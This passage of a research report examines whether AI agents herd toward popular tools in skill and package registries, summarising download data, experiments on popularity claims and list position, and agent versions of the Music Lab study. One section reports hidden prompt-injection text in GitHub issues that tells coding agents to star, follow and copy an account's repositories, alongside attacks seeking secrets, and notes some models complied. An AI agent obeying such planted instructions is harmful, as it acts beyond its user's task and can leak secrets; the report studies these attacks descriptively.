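AISI therefore warns that the figures may mostly reflect tools that developers are trying out. As a check, it compared them with usage records from Smithery, another registry of MCP servers. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so downloads seem to give too much weight to what developers want, though not hugely.

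Established companies also receive a disproportionate share of downloads. Official servers, from companies such as Stripe and Google, provide under 5% of the tools in AISI's data but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Agents copying one another could have contributed to this, but so could people trusting familiar companies more than unfamiliar developers.

### Downloads and votes on ClawHub

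ClawHub is so new that nearly all of its counts date from the period when agents could install skills themselves. Xiong and Zhang recorded 62.3 million downloads there by June 2026. The top 10% of skills had 46.93% of those downloads and the top 1% had 21.36%, while the median skill had 515 downloads.

In a Pólya urn model, thousands of equally good skills would start with equal installs, and each new install would go to a skill in proportion to the installs it already had. The top 10% would end up with about 33% of installs and the top 1% with under 6%. ClawHub's top skills are much further ahead than that. The difference could come from copying that favors leaders more than proportionally, or from quality, promotion or an earlier start. Forged downloads could also explain it, since skills in the top 1% averaged about 20,000 downloads each, roughly the number that Silverfort added to its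 test skill in March.

Skills in the less popular half of the registry averaged about 360 downloads each, even though 77.86% of all skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment. Many people may have downloaded skills without starring or commenting on them, but programs that download every skill for copying or analysis would produce the same pattern. Xiong and Zhang didn't test for such programs. If they accounted for 200 downloads of every skill, the top 10% of skills would have about 57% of the remaining downloads, so the published figure may understate how concentrated real demand is.

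ClawHub's install count should be less affected by robots, since it counts logged-in users. But Xiong and Zhang left it out of their analysis because some installs go unreported. The count also doesn't distinguish an agent from its owner, because both use the same login. skills.sh receives the agent's name with each install, but the name doesn't show whether the agent or its user picked the skill.

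Stars and comments are the closest thing ClawHub has to votes, but there are too few to show much about who is voting. Only 1.72% of skills had a comment. ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments during the study, so outsiders can no longer check it for signs that an agent wrote it. The shortage of votes also means that an agent comparing two obscure calendar skills will often find no stars on either, leaving downloads as the only popularity count that separates them.

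### Stars, and agents asked to give them

An automated build can download a package thousands of times without adding a GitHub star, which is one reason download and star counts diverge. In *ADK Arena*, AutoGen ranked much higher by stars than by downloads, and MetaGPT, another prominent kit, ranked 26th of 51 by downloads. A project can also have many stars but relatively few active contributors. AutoGPT, an early agent framework, gained 111,967 stars in one month but had fewer than nine code contributors per 1,000 stars. LangChain, which ranks first by downloads in *ADK Arena*, had 41 per 1,000.

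Installing a package doesn't star it, so agents affect star counts only if someone asks them to add stars or gives them a reason to.

Some developers already use agents to ask for GitHub stars. Under AIWG's *Star Prompt Addon*, five of the writing-assistance package's commands end with the agent asking the user to star the project. If the user agrees, the agent adds the star through the user's own GitHub login, so it looks like any other star. The user still decides, but might never have thought of starring the project if the agent hadn't asked.

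A more aggressive scheme gets stars from agents without involving the user. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for instructions that people can't see on the web page but agents receive. One account had posted the same bait issue (a public report of a bug or a task) in eleven of its own repositories. The hidden text required any agent that took on the task to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the repository before starting work. An agent that complied would add at least eleven stars.

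Neither case shows how often agents comply. Nakibly and Babo tested five models on the 43 attacks they had found in issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. But that figure combines requests for stars with attempts to steal passwords and other secrets, and a model might treat these differently. The 43 attacks came from a search of 142.7 million items, so hidden requests like these are too rare to have much effect on GitHub's totals. The search didn't cover open requests for stars, like AIWG's.

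### The missing share

It is technically possible to measure the share of each count that comes from agents, at least for those that don't hide that they are agents. Many coding agents leave identifying settings on the computer where they run a command, and Vercel publishes a small program, detect-agent, that looks for them. *Add AI coding agent detection telemetry* describes a similar check in Turborepo, a tool for building software that now includes the agent's name in its usage reports.

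Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, comes closest to measuring how much of today's popularity agents produce. It began tagging agents' requests in April 2026. Its *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) reports that by early June, Claude Code had made 48.6 million requests for 39,500 users, or about 1,230 per user, and Codex had made 36.4 million for 34,800 users. These requests include searches and uploads as well as downloads.

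The command-line program that tags agents can also list models by downloads, as in one of the post's examples. Hugging Face could therefore observe agents both reading a download count and adding to it. But its public data give only each agent's share of agent traffic. In June, for example, Codex made 19.8% of tagged requests, and agents without a registered name made 37.7%. Without the total for human traffic, outsiders can't work out what share of a model's downloads came from agents.

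Estimates exist for related activities. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found files or settings associated with coding agents in 12% of 128,018 GitHub projects, and evidence from individual code changes raised the estimate to between 15% and 19%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted how many changes to widely used packages disclosed AI involvement. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* sampled pull requests. In *The state of agent traffic in documentation (March 2026)*, Wang (2026) analysed who reads software manuals hosted by Mintlify, the company Wang co-founded.

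| Activity | Share involving agents | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to widely used packages | 5.32% | July 2026 | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |
| GitHub projects with traces of coding agents | 15–19% | October 2025 | *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* |
| Public pull requests | 21% | October 2026 | Amplifying |
| Requests to documentation sites | 45.3% | March 2026 | Wang |

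The figures for code are probably too low, because they depend on agents leaving a visible mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a thirtyfold gap between detection methods, so a study that relies on one kind of mark can miss most of the activity. The share in widely used packages has also risen, from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Wang's figure is the most relevant to how agents choose tools, since they may read a manual before deciding what to install. But the sites of Mintlify's customers may attract more agents than most sites, and one agent can request many pages for a single task.

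Package downloads and skill installs are the popularity signals that agents most plausibly already produce in large numbers, because agents download packages and install skills as part of their work. A weekly download count also covers only the past seven days, while GitHub's star totals include many years of stars from before agents could add them. Apart from forged stars, those totals are probably still mostly human. ClawHub's few stars and comments could come from humans or agents.

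This evidence doesn't show whether agents have passed the one-third threshold in the calendar example. The 37% suggested by the growth in Python downloads is above one third, but it would be a share of installs, and the threshold applies to choices. To measure the share of choices agents make, a registry would have to record whether the user named the tool or left the decision to the agent.

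## Do agents choose what is already popular?

Agents herd only if popularity counts change what they choose, so they could make most of the choices on a registry without herding. Calendar skill A, the worse one, gets 40 of every 100 installs when the counts are hidden. If agents make all the choices, A stays ahead only if showing the counts gains it more than 10 extra installs per 100. Researchers have measured effects above and below that threshold, mostly with shopping agents and invented listings.

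### Separating a count from a place in the list

The effect of a popularity signal on a single choice is a difference between two probabilities, with everything else about the listings unchanged:

effect = P(agent chooses A when A carries the signal) − P(agent chooses A when it doesn't)

A registry's own records can't show how much the install count itself influences an agent's choice, because when a list is sorted by installs, the agent may pick the top entry only because it is listed first.

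An experimenter can remove the advantage of position by showing two listings in both orders equally often. Suppose an agent takes the first of two identical listings 86% of the time. Without a signal, it picks A 86% of the time when A comes first and 14% when A comes second, which averages 50%. Suppose adding a line that calls A popular raises those figures to 95% and 41%. The average is then 68%, an increase of 18 percentage points. Moving the line to B in half the trials also cancels out any preference the agent has for A's name.

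The average alone doesn't distinguish an agent with no preference from one that always takes the first result, because both pick A half the time.

### Claims about users and stars

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use and offered models two copies of the tool each request needed. One copy had an extra sentence in its description, and each pair appeared in both orders. When the extra sentence was "Trusted by over 10,000 users worldwide", GPT-4.1 correctly used that copy in 56.8% of cases and the plain copy in 45.3%. These figures can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both copies. With a claim of over 1,000 GitHub stars, the figures were 59.1% and 50.0%. Both claims had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

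The size of the number made almost no difference. With ten million users instead of ten thousand, GPT-4.1's figures were 57.4% and 45.2%, and 100,000 stars did no better than 1,000. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the presence of a popularity claim, not its size. If agents treat registry counts the same way, a tool would gain from being popular enough to advertise it, but a growing lead would add nothing. The experiment doesn't settle this, because only one copy in each pair included a claim, whereas a registry shows a number beside both tools.

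Other sentences in a tool's description had a much larger effect. When one copy's description said the tool was "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used that copy in 79.7% of cases and the plain one in 18.6%. Reasoning before answering didn't protect against popularity claims. In a larger set of requests, o4-mini, a reasoning model, used the copy with 100,000 claimed users in 58.8% of cases and the plain copy in 27.3%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1, which used them in 64.7% and 51.4% of cases.

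In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on two small, newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which had to call one of two tools. (This is not the Wang who analysed traffic to Mintlify's software manuals.) Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Calling a tool popular "among agent developers", with no number attached, raised its share of choices by 18 points for nano and 16 for mini. Calling it "world-class" raised it by more, 31 points for nano and 39 for mini.

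An effect of 16 to 18 points would be enough to keep A ahead of B if it also held when B is the better tool, but the effect may be smaller than that. On three types of task that Wang held back to check the results, the effect survived correction for multiple tests when all four kinds of praise were combined, but not for any single kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang tested in a less strict earlier study, barely responded to the claim of popularity.

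### Reviews, ratings and badges

A shop page, like a registry, shows a count for every product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version, they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Three models then each bought one item per page.

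Each row of the table shows how one change alters the rate at which a model chooses a product, starting from 10%. Allouah and colleagues report the middle two figures directly, and the first and last follow from the coefficients they estimated.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
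| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models preferred products with more reviews, but doubling the number of reviews had less effect than raising the rating by a tenth of a star. A badge from the shop greatly increased a product's chances of being chosen, while a "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced them. If a registry gave such a badge to its most-installed skills, agents would therefore favor those skills much more strongly than they would from install counts alone.

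These results also give estimates of r, the power that sets the strength of feedback in the cumulative-advantage models. Allouah and colleagues assume that a product's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight of all eight products, and that the weight includes the number of reviews raised to a power. This has the same form as a^r / (a^r + b^r). They estimate this power at 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1.

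All three estimates are below 1, the level at which an early lead can become permanent. If tools A and B would get 40% and 60% of new installs on intrinsic appeal alone, a lead of 1,020 to 980 would raise A's share to just under 41%. A would need 1.7 to 2.7 times B's count to reach half, depending on the model, and even then B would eventually catch up. The estimates are based on review counts rather than installs, and the researchers changed those counts only moderately, so the results may not hold for a tool with a hundred times its rival's total. The estimates also assume that a higher count doesn't move the tool up the page.

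### What popularity can outweigh

When two options are otherwise equal, even a trivial detail can tip an agent's choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence to the description of one of two matched pairs of headphones. When the sentence called the headphones a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, GPT-4o chose them in all 144 trials at equal prices. It also chose the headphones almost every time when the sentence only mentioned a printed serial number. Counting only wins would therefore make the two sentences look equally persuasive.

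The researchers therefore raised the price of the headphones that had the extra sentence until GPT-4o chose them half the time. They used eight price levels and balanced the order and which product had the sentence.

| Sentence added to one product | Extra price that cancels it out |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| A note about a printed serial number | 2.0% |
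| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% |

If A and B each cost $10, a claim that A had 1,000 customers would lose its advantage once A cost 13 cents more, while the strongest claim would keep its advantage until A cost $2.14 more. Mild claims of popularity did little more than break ties. The effect jumps when the wording changes from a number of customers to "best-selling", and Faghih and colleagues found that larger numbers alone hardly mattered. Being the leader may therefore matter more than the total, and a skill can lead a leaderboard by a single install.

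Results differed between models. For Claude Sonnet, the two strongest sentences were worth 1.8% and 8.0% of the price. Comparing models this way is rough, because when a model reacts strongly to price, a smaller price difference outweighs its other preferences. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that the exact percentages shift by several points when they reword the question.

Praise also made one model more likely to choose a tool that couldn't do the job, which is a more serious disadvantage than price. In one of Wang's tests, the request was for a meeting with 40 attendees, and one tool allowed 5 attendees while the other allowed 100. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5-attendee tool in 5% of trials when neither description contained praise, and in 35% when that tool's description called it popular, world-class, expert-approved and sure to delight users. GPT-5.4-mini never chose it. Neither model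 ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise its description contained.

Among the inadequate tools, nano most often chose those whose limits took some working out, such as a maximum file size in different units from the request. Popularity was only one of the four kinds of praise, so its share of the 30-point rise is unknown. Still, the agent had the information it needed and picked the worse tool anyway, which is a one-shot version of the error people worry about with registries.

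### First in the list, first to answer

In Wang's experiments, position affected choices more than claimed popularity did, with the same models and tasks. When the two listings were identical, nano and mini chose the first about 72 points more often than the second. Claiming that a listing was popular raised its selection rate by 16 to 18 points. Faghih and colleagues found a similar position effect in GPT-4.1, which correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

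The preferred position varies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. In the mock shop, all three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Neither telling the models to ignore position nor replacing the page with a plain text list made much difference. With nano, the gap vanished when only one tool covered the right region, so position matters most when the descriptions give the agent little reason to prefer one option.

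A registry that sorts by installs puts more popular skills higher in the list. Suppose A's 40-install lead puts it above B, and that this helps A as much as being in the top row of the mock shop rather than the bottom row. A's share of new installs would then be about 70% with Claude Sonnet 4, 66% with GPT-4.1 and 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with just under 41% from the install counts alone. Two of the three models would keep A, the worse skill, ahead, and nearly all of the effect would come from the order of the list.

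In some markets, speed strongly affects which offer agents choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received. The agents chose the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 showed the least favouritism in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents accepted the first adequate offer instead of comparing several.

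False claims of popularity had much less effect on the stronger models. When some businesses falsely advertised more than 50,000 satisfied customers and a number-one rating, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted the claims, while two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more of their payments to those businesses. The resistance might come from better information, since these agents could ask about menus and prices, while the agents in the two-tool tests had only a description.

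The same three stronger models also showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results, which seems to conflict with the other studies. This is probably because a customer's agent could write to several businesses before paying any of them, so the top result wasn't always the first to make an offer. An agent installing a calendar skill usually doesn't write to anyone before choosing. It opens the top result, and if that skill books the meeting, it has no reason to look at B.

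### Developers and inflated counts

People also respond to popularity claims when they shop. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. In some trials, one product had a line under its title, such as a claim that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. These lines moved people's choices by 9.9 points on average, but that figure covers five kinds of message, including expert endorsements and special offers, as well as popularity claims. Agents responded to such lines, prices, ratings and order, and their largest response was more than 90 points.

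Programmers choosing packages may be harder to sway. In the first of two field experiments in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel randomly picked 100 of the 622 Python packages that were newly listed on PyPI in April 2023 and had public GitHub repositories. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. The median package gained 20 stars if it was starred only by acquaintances, and 69 if it also received purchased stars. Over the next five months, the starred packages had no measurable increase in downloads compared with the others, and got no more bug reports or code contributions.

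In the second experiment, the researchers inflated the download counts of 4,823 packages, chosen at random from 23,965, by downloading each one 100 times with a script. This raised the median total from about 20 to 100. Four months later, the gap between the median inflated package and the median untouched one was still 72 to 75 downloads, roughly what the script had added. If the higher count had attracted real users, the gap should have grown.

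Shen, Sood and Weitzel suggest that programmers are cautious because a bad choice can break their software or let an attacker in. Programmers can also read a package's documentation and see how active its maintainers are, and many know that stars can be bought. This explanation fits an earlier field experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in which adding upvotes to posts on a news site raised their later ratings, except for posts about information technology.

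The three researchers predict, but have not shown, that coding agents may behave differently from programmers because they install packages with little human oversight and choose partly from what they learned in training. Agents can also test packages with little effort, so they could be more careful than programmers, though they may not be.

The null results don't rule out a substantial effect on people. In the second experiment, the 95% confidence interval for growth in the gap ran from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day, or about 15 downloads in either direction over the 145 days. Suppose the higher count raised each potential user's chance of choosing a package by 18 percentage points, as the word "popular" did with GPT-5.4-nano. The extra downloads would still fit inside the interval if fewer than about 80 people considered the median package during that time. For average downloads, which a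 few very popular packages dominate, the data can't exclude even an effect of 611,000 downloads per package.

The doses were also small, for ethical reasons. A package with 69 stars is still obscure and falls below the 100-star threshold in Vercel's find-skills, so an agent following that rule would have treated it the same as a package with no stars. Silverfort's forged skill on ClawHub had more than 20,000 false downloads, about 200 times as many as each package in the second experiment received.

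### The experiment nobody has run

Most of these measurements come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and such results can go out of date quickly. In the mock shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row before an update and the top row after it. For models from 2026, the main evidence on popularity is Wang's study, which covers two small OpenAI models and has weaker data on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a 2026 model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. The claim of 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% of the price to Jev, and the claim of 100,000 was worth 15.4%.

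Li and colleagues tested five models in August and September 2026, but the tools in their experiment carried no popularity figures.

No published experiment appears to have varied the star or download counts that a coding agent sees while it chooses a package. Varying the sentences in a description is an imperfect substitute, because the seller writes the description, while a registry's count comes from a third party. An agent might reasonably trust the count more, or it might never look at it.

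Seeing what is popular may also change how many things agents choose. Experiments that force a choice between two tools can't measure this, but real agents can also write their own code or install nothing. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents that could select as many papers as they liked chose an average of 14.3 out of 114 when they saw earlier agents' choices and 17.3 when they didn't.

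An experiment that changed only the install counts could both separate copying from a shared preference and measure how strong the copying is. The experimenter would set A's installs at 1,020, 10,000 or 100,000 and keep B's at 980. The rate at which A's share rises would give r for installs, and the same trials would show how large a lead it takes before the agent picks the worse skill. Shen, Sood and Weitzel proposed a test of this kind in May 2026 and noted that, unlike their own experiments, it needs no false stars on a live site.

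## Do rankings made by agents correct themselves?

Even if install counts sway agents, calendar skill B, the better one, can still overtake A. Suppose A has 80% of the installs so far, and only 40 of the next 100 agents would install it if the counts were hidden. If 85 install it with the counts visible, its share grows. If 65 do, the counts have clearly influenced them, but A's share still falls, so later agents see a smaller lead and fewer of them follow it. In experiments, rankings made by people have usually corrected themselves in this way. Hashemi and colleagues found in October 2026 that rankings made by agents generally didn't. However, their agents were choosing songs rather than skills, and the strongest models' choices stayed much closer to the songs' intrinsic appeal than the weakest models' did.

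### One music market, run many times

A registry has only one history, so its counts can't show whether A leads because of quality or luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that visitors didn't know. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, chose songs to listen to, rated each one as it played, and could then download it.

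The site randomly assigned each newcomer to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they entered one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world kept its own counts, which started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent condition measured its intrinsic appeal. The songs and the mix of visitors were the same in all eight worlds, so differences between the worlds came from chance and from people's reactions to it.

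In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs were at the top.

Showing the counts made success more unequal in both experiments. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has everything. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that it was about 0.19 when people chose independently, and rose by 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. The counts also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

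The second experiment had the larger effects, but it changed the order of the songs as well as the layout, so it doesn't show how much the numbers mattered. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a later experiment in which ranking increased unpredictability more than popularity information did. Another experiment, in a supervised computer lab, found no effect of social influence.

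### Turning the ranking upside down

Salganik and Watts then tested whether a false lead would last. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 study with 12,207 participants, they let visitors build up genuine counts and then inverted them in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular one and dropped to the bottom of the list, the second most popular swapped with the second least popular, and so on. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but the best songs recovered.

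In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) re-examined the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one. The worse song's advantage shrank in every pair. Among the second half of the visitors who came after the swap, the original favourite was downloaded more often than the song that had taken its place, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other, even though visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find it.

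### When a wrong lead lasts

Van de Rijt proposed testing whether an inferior option can keep its lead, which it does only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Otherwise, each group of choosers passes on a weaker signal than it received.

Suppose A has 1,020 of 2,000 installs, or 51%, and B has the rest. Each agent's chance of installing A is halfway between A's current share and its intrinsic appeal of 40%. A at first gets 45.5% of new installs, which lowers its share, so later agents install it slightly less often. B takes the lead after about 420 more installs, and A's share keeps falling towards 40%. If agents instead give the current share 90% of the weight, B still takes the lead, but only after about 3,200 more installs. In that case, an experiment that stopped after 1,000 new installs would seem to show that A's lead was permanent.

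The outcome differs when agents respond only to which skill is ahead. In the earlier example, A has only 51% of past installs but gets 70% of new ones because it leads, so it passes the test for a lasting lead.

People usually don't copy a popular error often enough to sustain it. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, participants heard several actors give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched another line, then gave their own. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, far less than the 100% of earlier speakers who had given it. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%.

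In the original Music Lab data, van de Rijt compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. For each half, he calculated the rank correlation between the songs' ranking in that half and their ranking by intrinsic appeal. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the sorted one, and 15 of the 16 worlds showed an increase.

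Even people who ignore the counts wouldn't reproduce the ranking perfectly, because small samples differ partly by chance. Samples of the same size from the independent condition had second-half correlations of 0.79 and 0.75. Correction was therefore nearly complete when the songs appeared in a grid, but clearly unfinished when the site sorted them by downloads.

### Why people recover

One reason may be that people give too much weight to their own information. Van de Rijt reanalysed an experiment in which participants were paid for correctly guessing which of two urns a ball came from, after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Cascade theory predicts that a rational person facing a unanimous run of guesses should ignore their own ball, but many people didn't. Weizsäcker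 (2010) found a similar tendency across the 13 datasets that Eyster and Rabin cite. People who rely too much on their own information are somewhat less accurate, but their guesses give everyone after them new information.

The popularity signal itself may also have helped correct the ranking in Music Lab. Nobody had time to try all 48 songs, so early visitors often missed the best ones. Once a few people had found a good song, its download count led others to it.

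Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. It had seven choices, each between two options, and the less appealing option started with the more favourable count. The experiment had more participants than the earlier studies and continued until the shares settled. The more appealing option won in every trial.

He limited his claim to situations where people can still find the unpopular option. An agent that reads only the first few results in a registry may never see that option. His review also left out cases where popularity makes an option more valuable, as it may with software that improves through use.

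### The same market with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues adapted Music Lab to language models. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked exactly four, read their lyrics, and then decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

The experiment ran 12,960 agents on each of 13 models. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, without seeing the counts. The rest were split into 16 worlds of 720 agents, where all counts started at zero. Eight worlds showed the counts but listed the titles in a random order for each agent ("weak influence"). The other eight listed the most recommended titles first ("strong influence").

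The researchers used three main measures. The first is divergence, which measures how far the final shares in a world moved away from the shares when counts were hidden:

divergence = sum over all songs of [share with counts × ln(share with counts / share without counts)]

(They add half a recommendation to each song's total first, so that no share is zero.)

If A gets 40% of installs without counts and 51% with them, the divergence is 0.02. If A instead gets 70% with counts, the divergence is 0.18. The divergence is zero when the two shares are identical.

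The second is unpredictability:

unpredictability = average gap in a song's share between every pair of worlds, averaged over all songs

Suppose A ends with 70%, 70% and 30% in three worlds. The gaps between pairs of worlds are 0, 40 and 40 points, so the average is about 27 points, and B's average is the same. If A got 70% in all three worlds, unpredictability would be zero even though the worse skill led in every world, but divergence would reveal that error.

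The third measures self-correction in the same way as van de Rijt's reanalysis:

self-correction = rank correlation with intrinsic appeal in the second half − the same correlation in the first half

Suppose four skills rank B, A, D, E by intrinsic appeal. In the first half of the installs, their order is A, B, E, D, which has a correlation of 0.6 with appeal. In the second half, it is B, A, E, D, which has a correlation of 0.8. The measure is the increase, +0.2, which shows that the ranking has moved towards intrinsic appeal.

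### What the counts changed

All 13 models changed the mix of songs they recommended when they could see the counts. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Under weak influence the titles appeared in random order, so the effect there came from the counts alone and not from position.

This is stronger evidence of copying than the shopping experiments provided, perhaps because an agent choosing four songs from 48 has little information besides the titles and the counts, whereas a shopping agent sees prices and ratings. An agent could recommend only songs it had chosen to read, so the counts could affect both which songs it read and what it thought of them.

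Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of about 2.4 percentage points between two worlds running on the same model. That is more than the average share, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. Between two groups of independent agents, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Shared preferences can't explain why shares differed so much between worlds with the same model and the same songs.

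For all 13 models under strong influence, and for 12 of them under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 agents also predicted later popularity better than intrinsic appeal did. These correlations overstate the effect of early luck, because the choices of 30 agents running on the same model are a fairly good sample of that model's preferences. Luck still clearly mattered a lot for some models.

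| Population, strong influence | Capability score | Final shares and intrinsic appeal (correlation) | First 30 choosers and later ones (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | over 0.99 |

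(The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.)

With Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, the final ranking almost entirely reflected what the first 30 agents happened to choose. The three strongest models were slightly more predictable than people when influence was strong, and their final shares matched intrinsic appeal better than people's did. But even with the counts hidden, these models' preferences were much more concentrated than people's, which makes it easier for a correlation between appeal and final share to survive.

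Among the 13 models, those with higher capability scores diverged less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also diverged less on average. Most of the stronger models were reasoning models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

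Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four also helped. Under strong influence, divergence fell for every model, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. An agent that opens more skill descriptions before installing one should therefore depend less on the ranking, though the ranking may still influence it.

### Did the agents recover?

People moved towards intrinsic appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Agents moved both towards and away from it, and under strong influence their changes averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that agents are more prone than people to runaway cascades that don't reliably correct themselves.

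This conclusion is well supported for the weakest models. Gemma 3 4B ended far from its own preferences, so there was plenty to correct. A change near zero is harder to interpret for the strongest models, because a ranking that closely matches intrinsic appeal from the start has little room to improve. It could get the same score as a ranking that is badly wrong and stuck. The average across models combines both situations.

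The measure also depends only on ranks. If A were one of two calendar skills and its share fell from 90% in the first half to 60% in the second, most of the error would be gone. But A would still rank first, so the measure would show no change.

Each world also ended after 720 agents, and the researchers don't rule out later correction. In the calendar example with 90% weight on the count, B needed about 3,200 more installs to overtake a lead of 40, so in a world this small, weak correction and permanent lock-in could look very similar.

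The comparison with people has further problems because the tasks differed. The human participants listened to real music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics, had to choose exactly four songs, and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause of any gap between the human and agent results.

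The comparison with people may make the agents look better than they should. People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models chose fairly evenly from all 48 positions. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have happened because people didn't scroll down, and people may be even less susceptible to counts than the results suggest.

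### From songs to software

There is no wrong song for a population to recommend, so its recommendations can only be compared with the songs it would have chosen independently. A calendar skill can also be judged by whether it books the meeting. If agents choosing independently would mistakenly prefer A, a cascade that moves them to B would improve their choices, even though it would count as divergence.

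The song agents also never learned the results of their choices. An agent that installs a calendar skill can see whether it works, and could try the other one if it doesn't. This should make correction easier, but later agents would see only part of the result because ClawHub's install count doesn't reflect uninstalls.

Each population ran on a single model, with personas as the only source of variety. A population with several models might recover faster, because some agents would choose options other than the early leader. It could also do worse if the first few agents ran on a weak model and later agents on stronger models followed the resulting counts. The experiment did not test populations that mixed models or combined people and agents.

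Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable model in the experiment. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, but nobody appears to have published results for them. If the trend across the 13 models continues, newer ones should diverge less. Whether they would correct the remaining errors is less clear, because Hashemi and colleagues found that lower susceptibility didn't guarantee self-correction. The researchers also expect that harder tasks, communication between agents or rewards for agreeing could make cascades more likely again.

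### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) avoids the problem of taste by using questions with right answers. Qu, Fu and Hu gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

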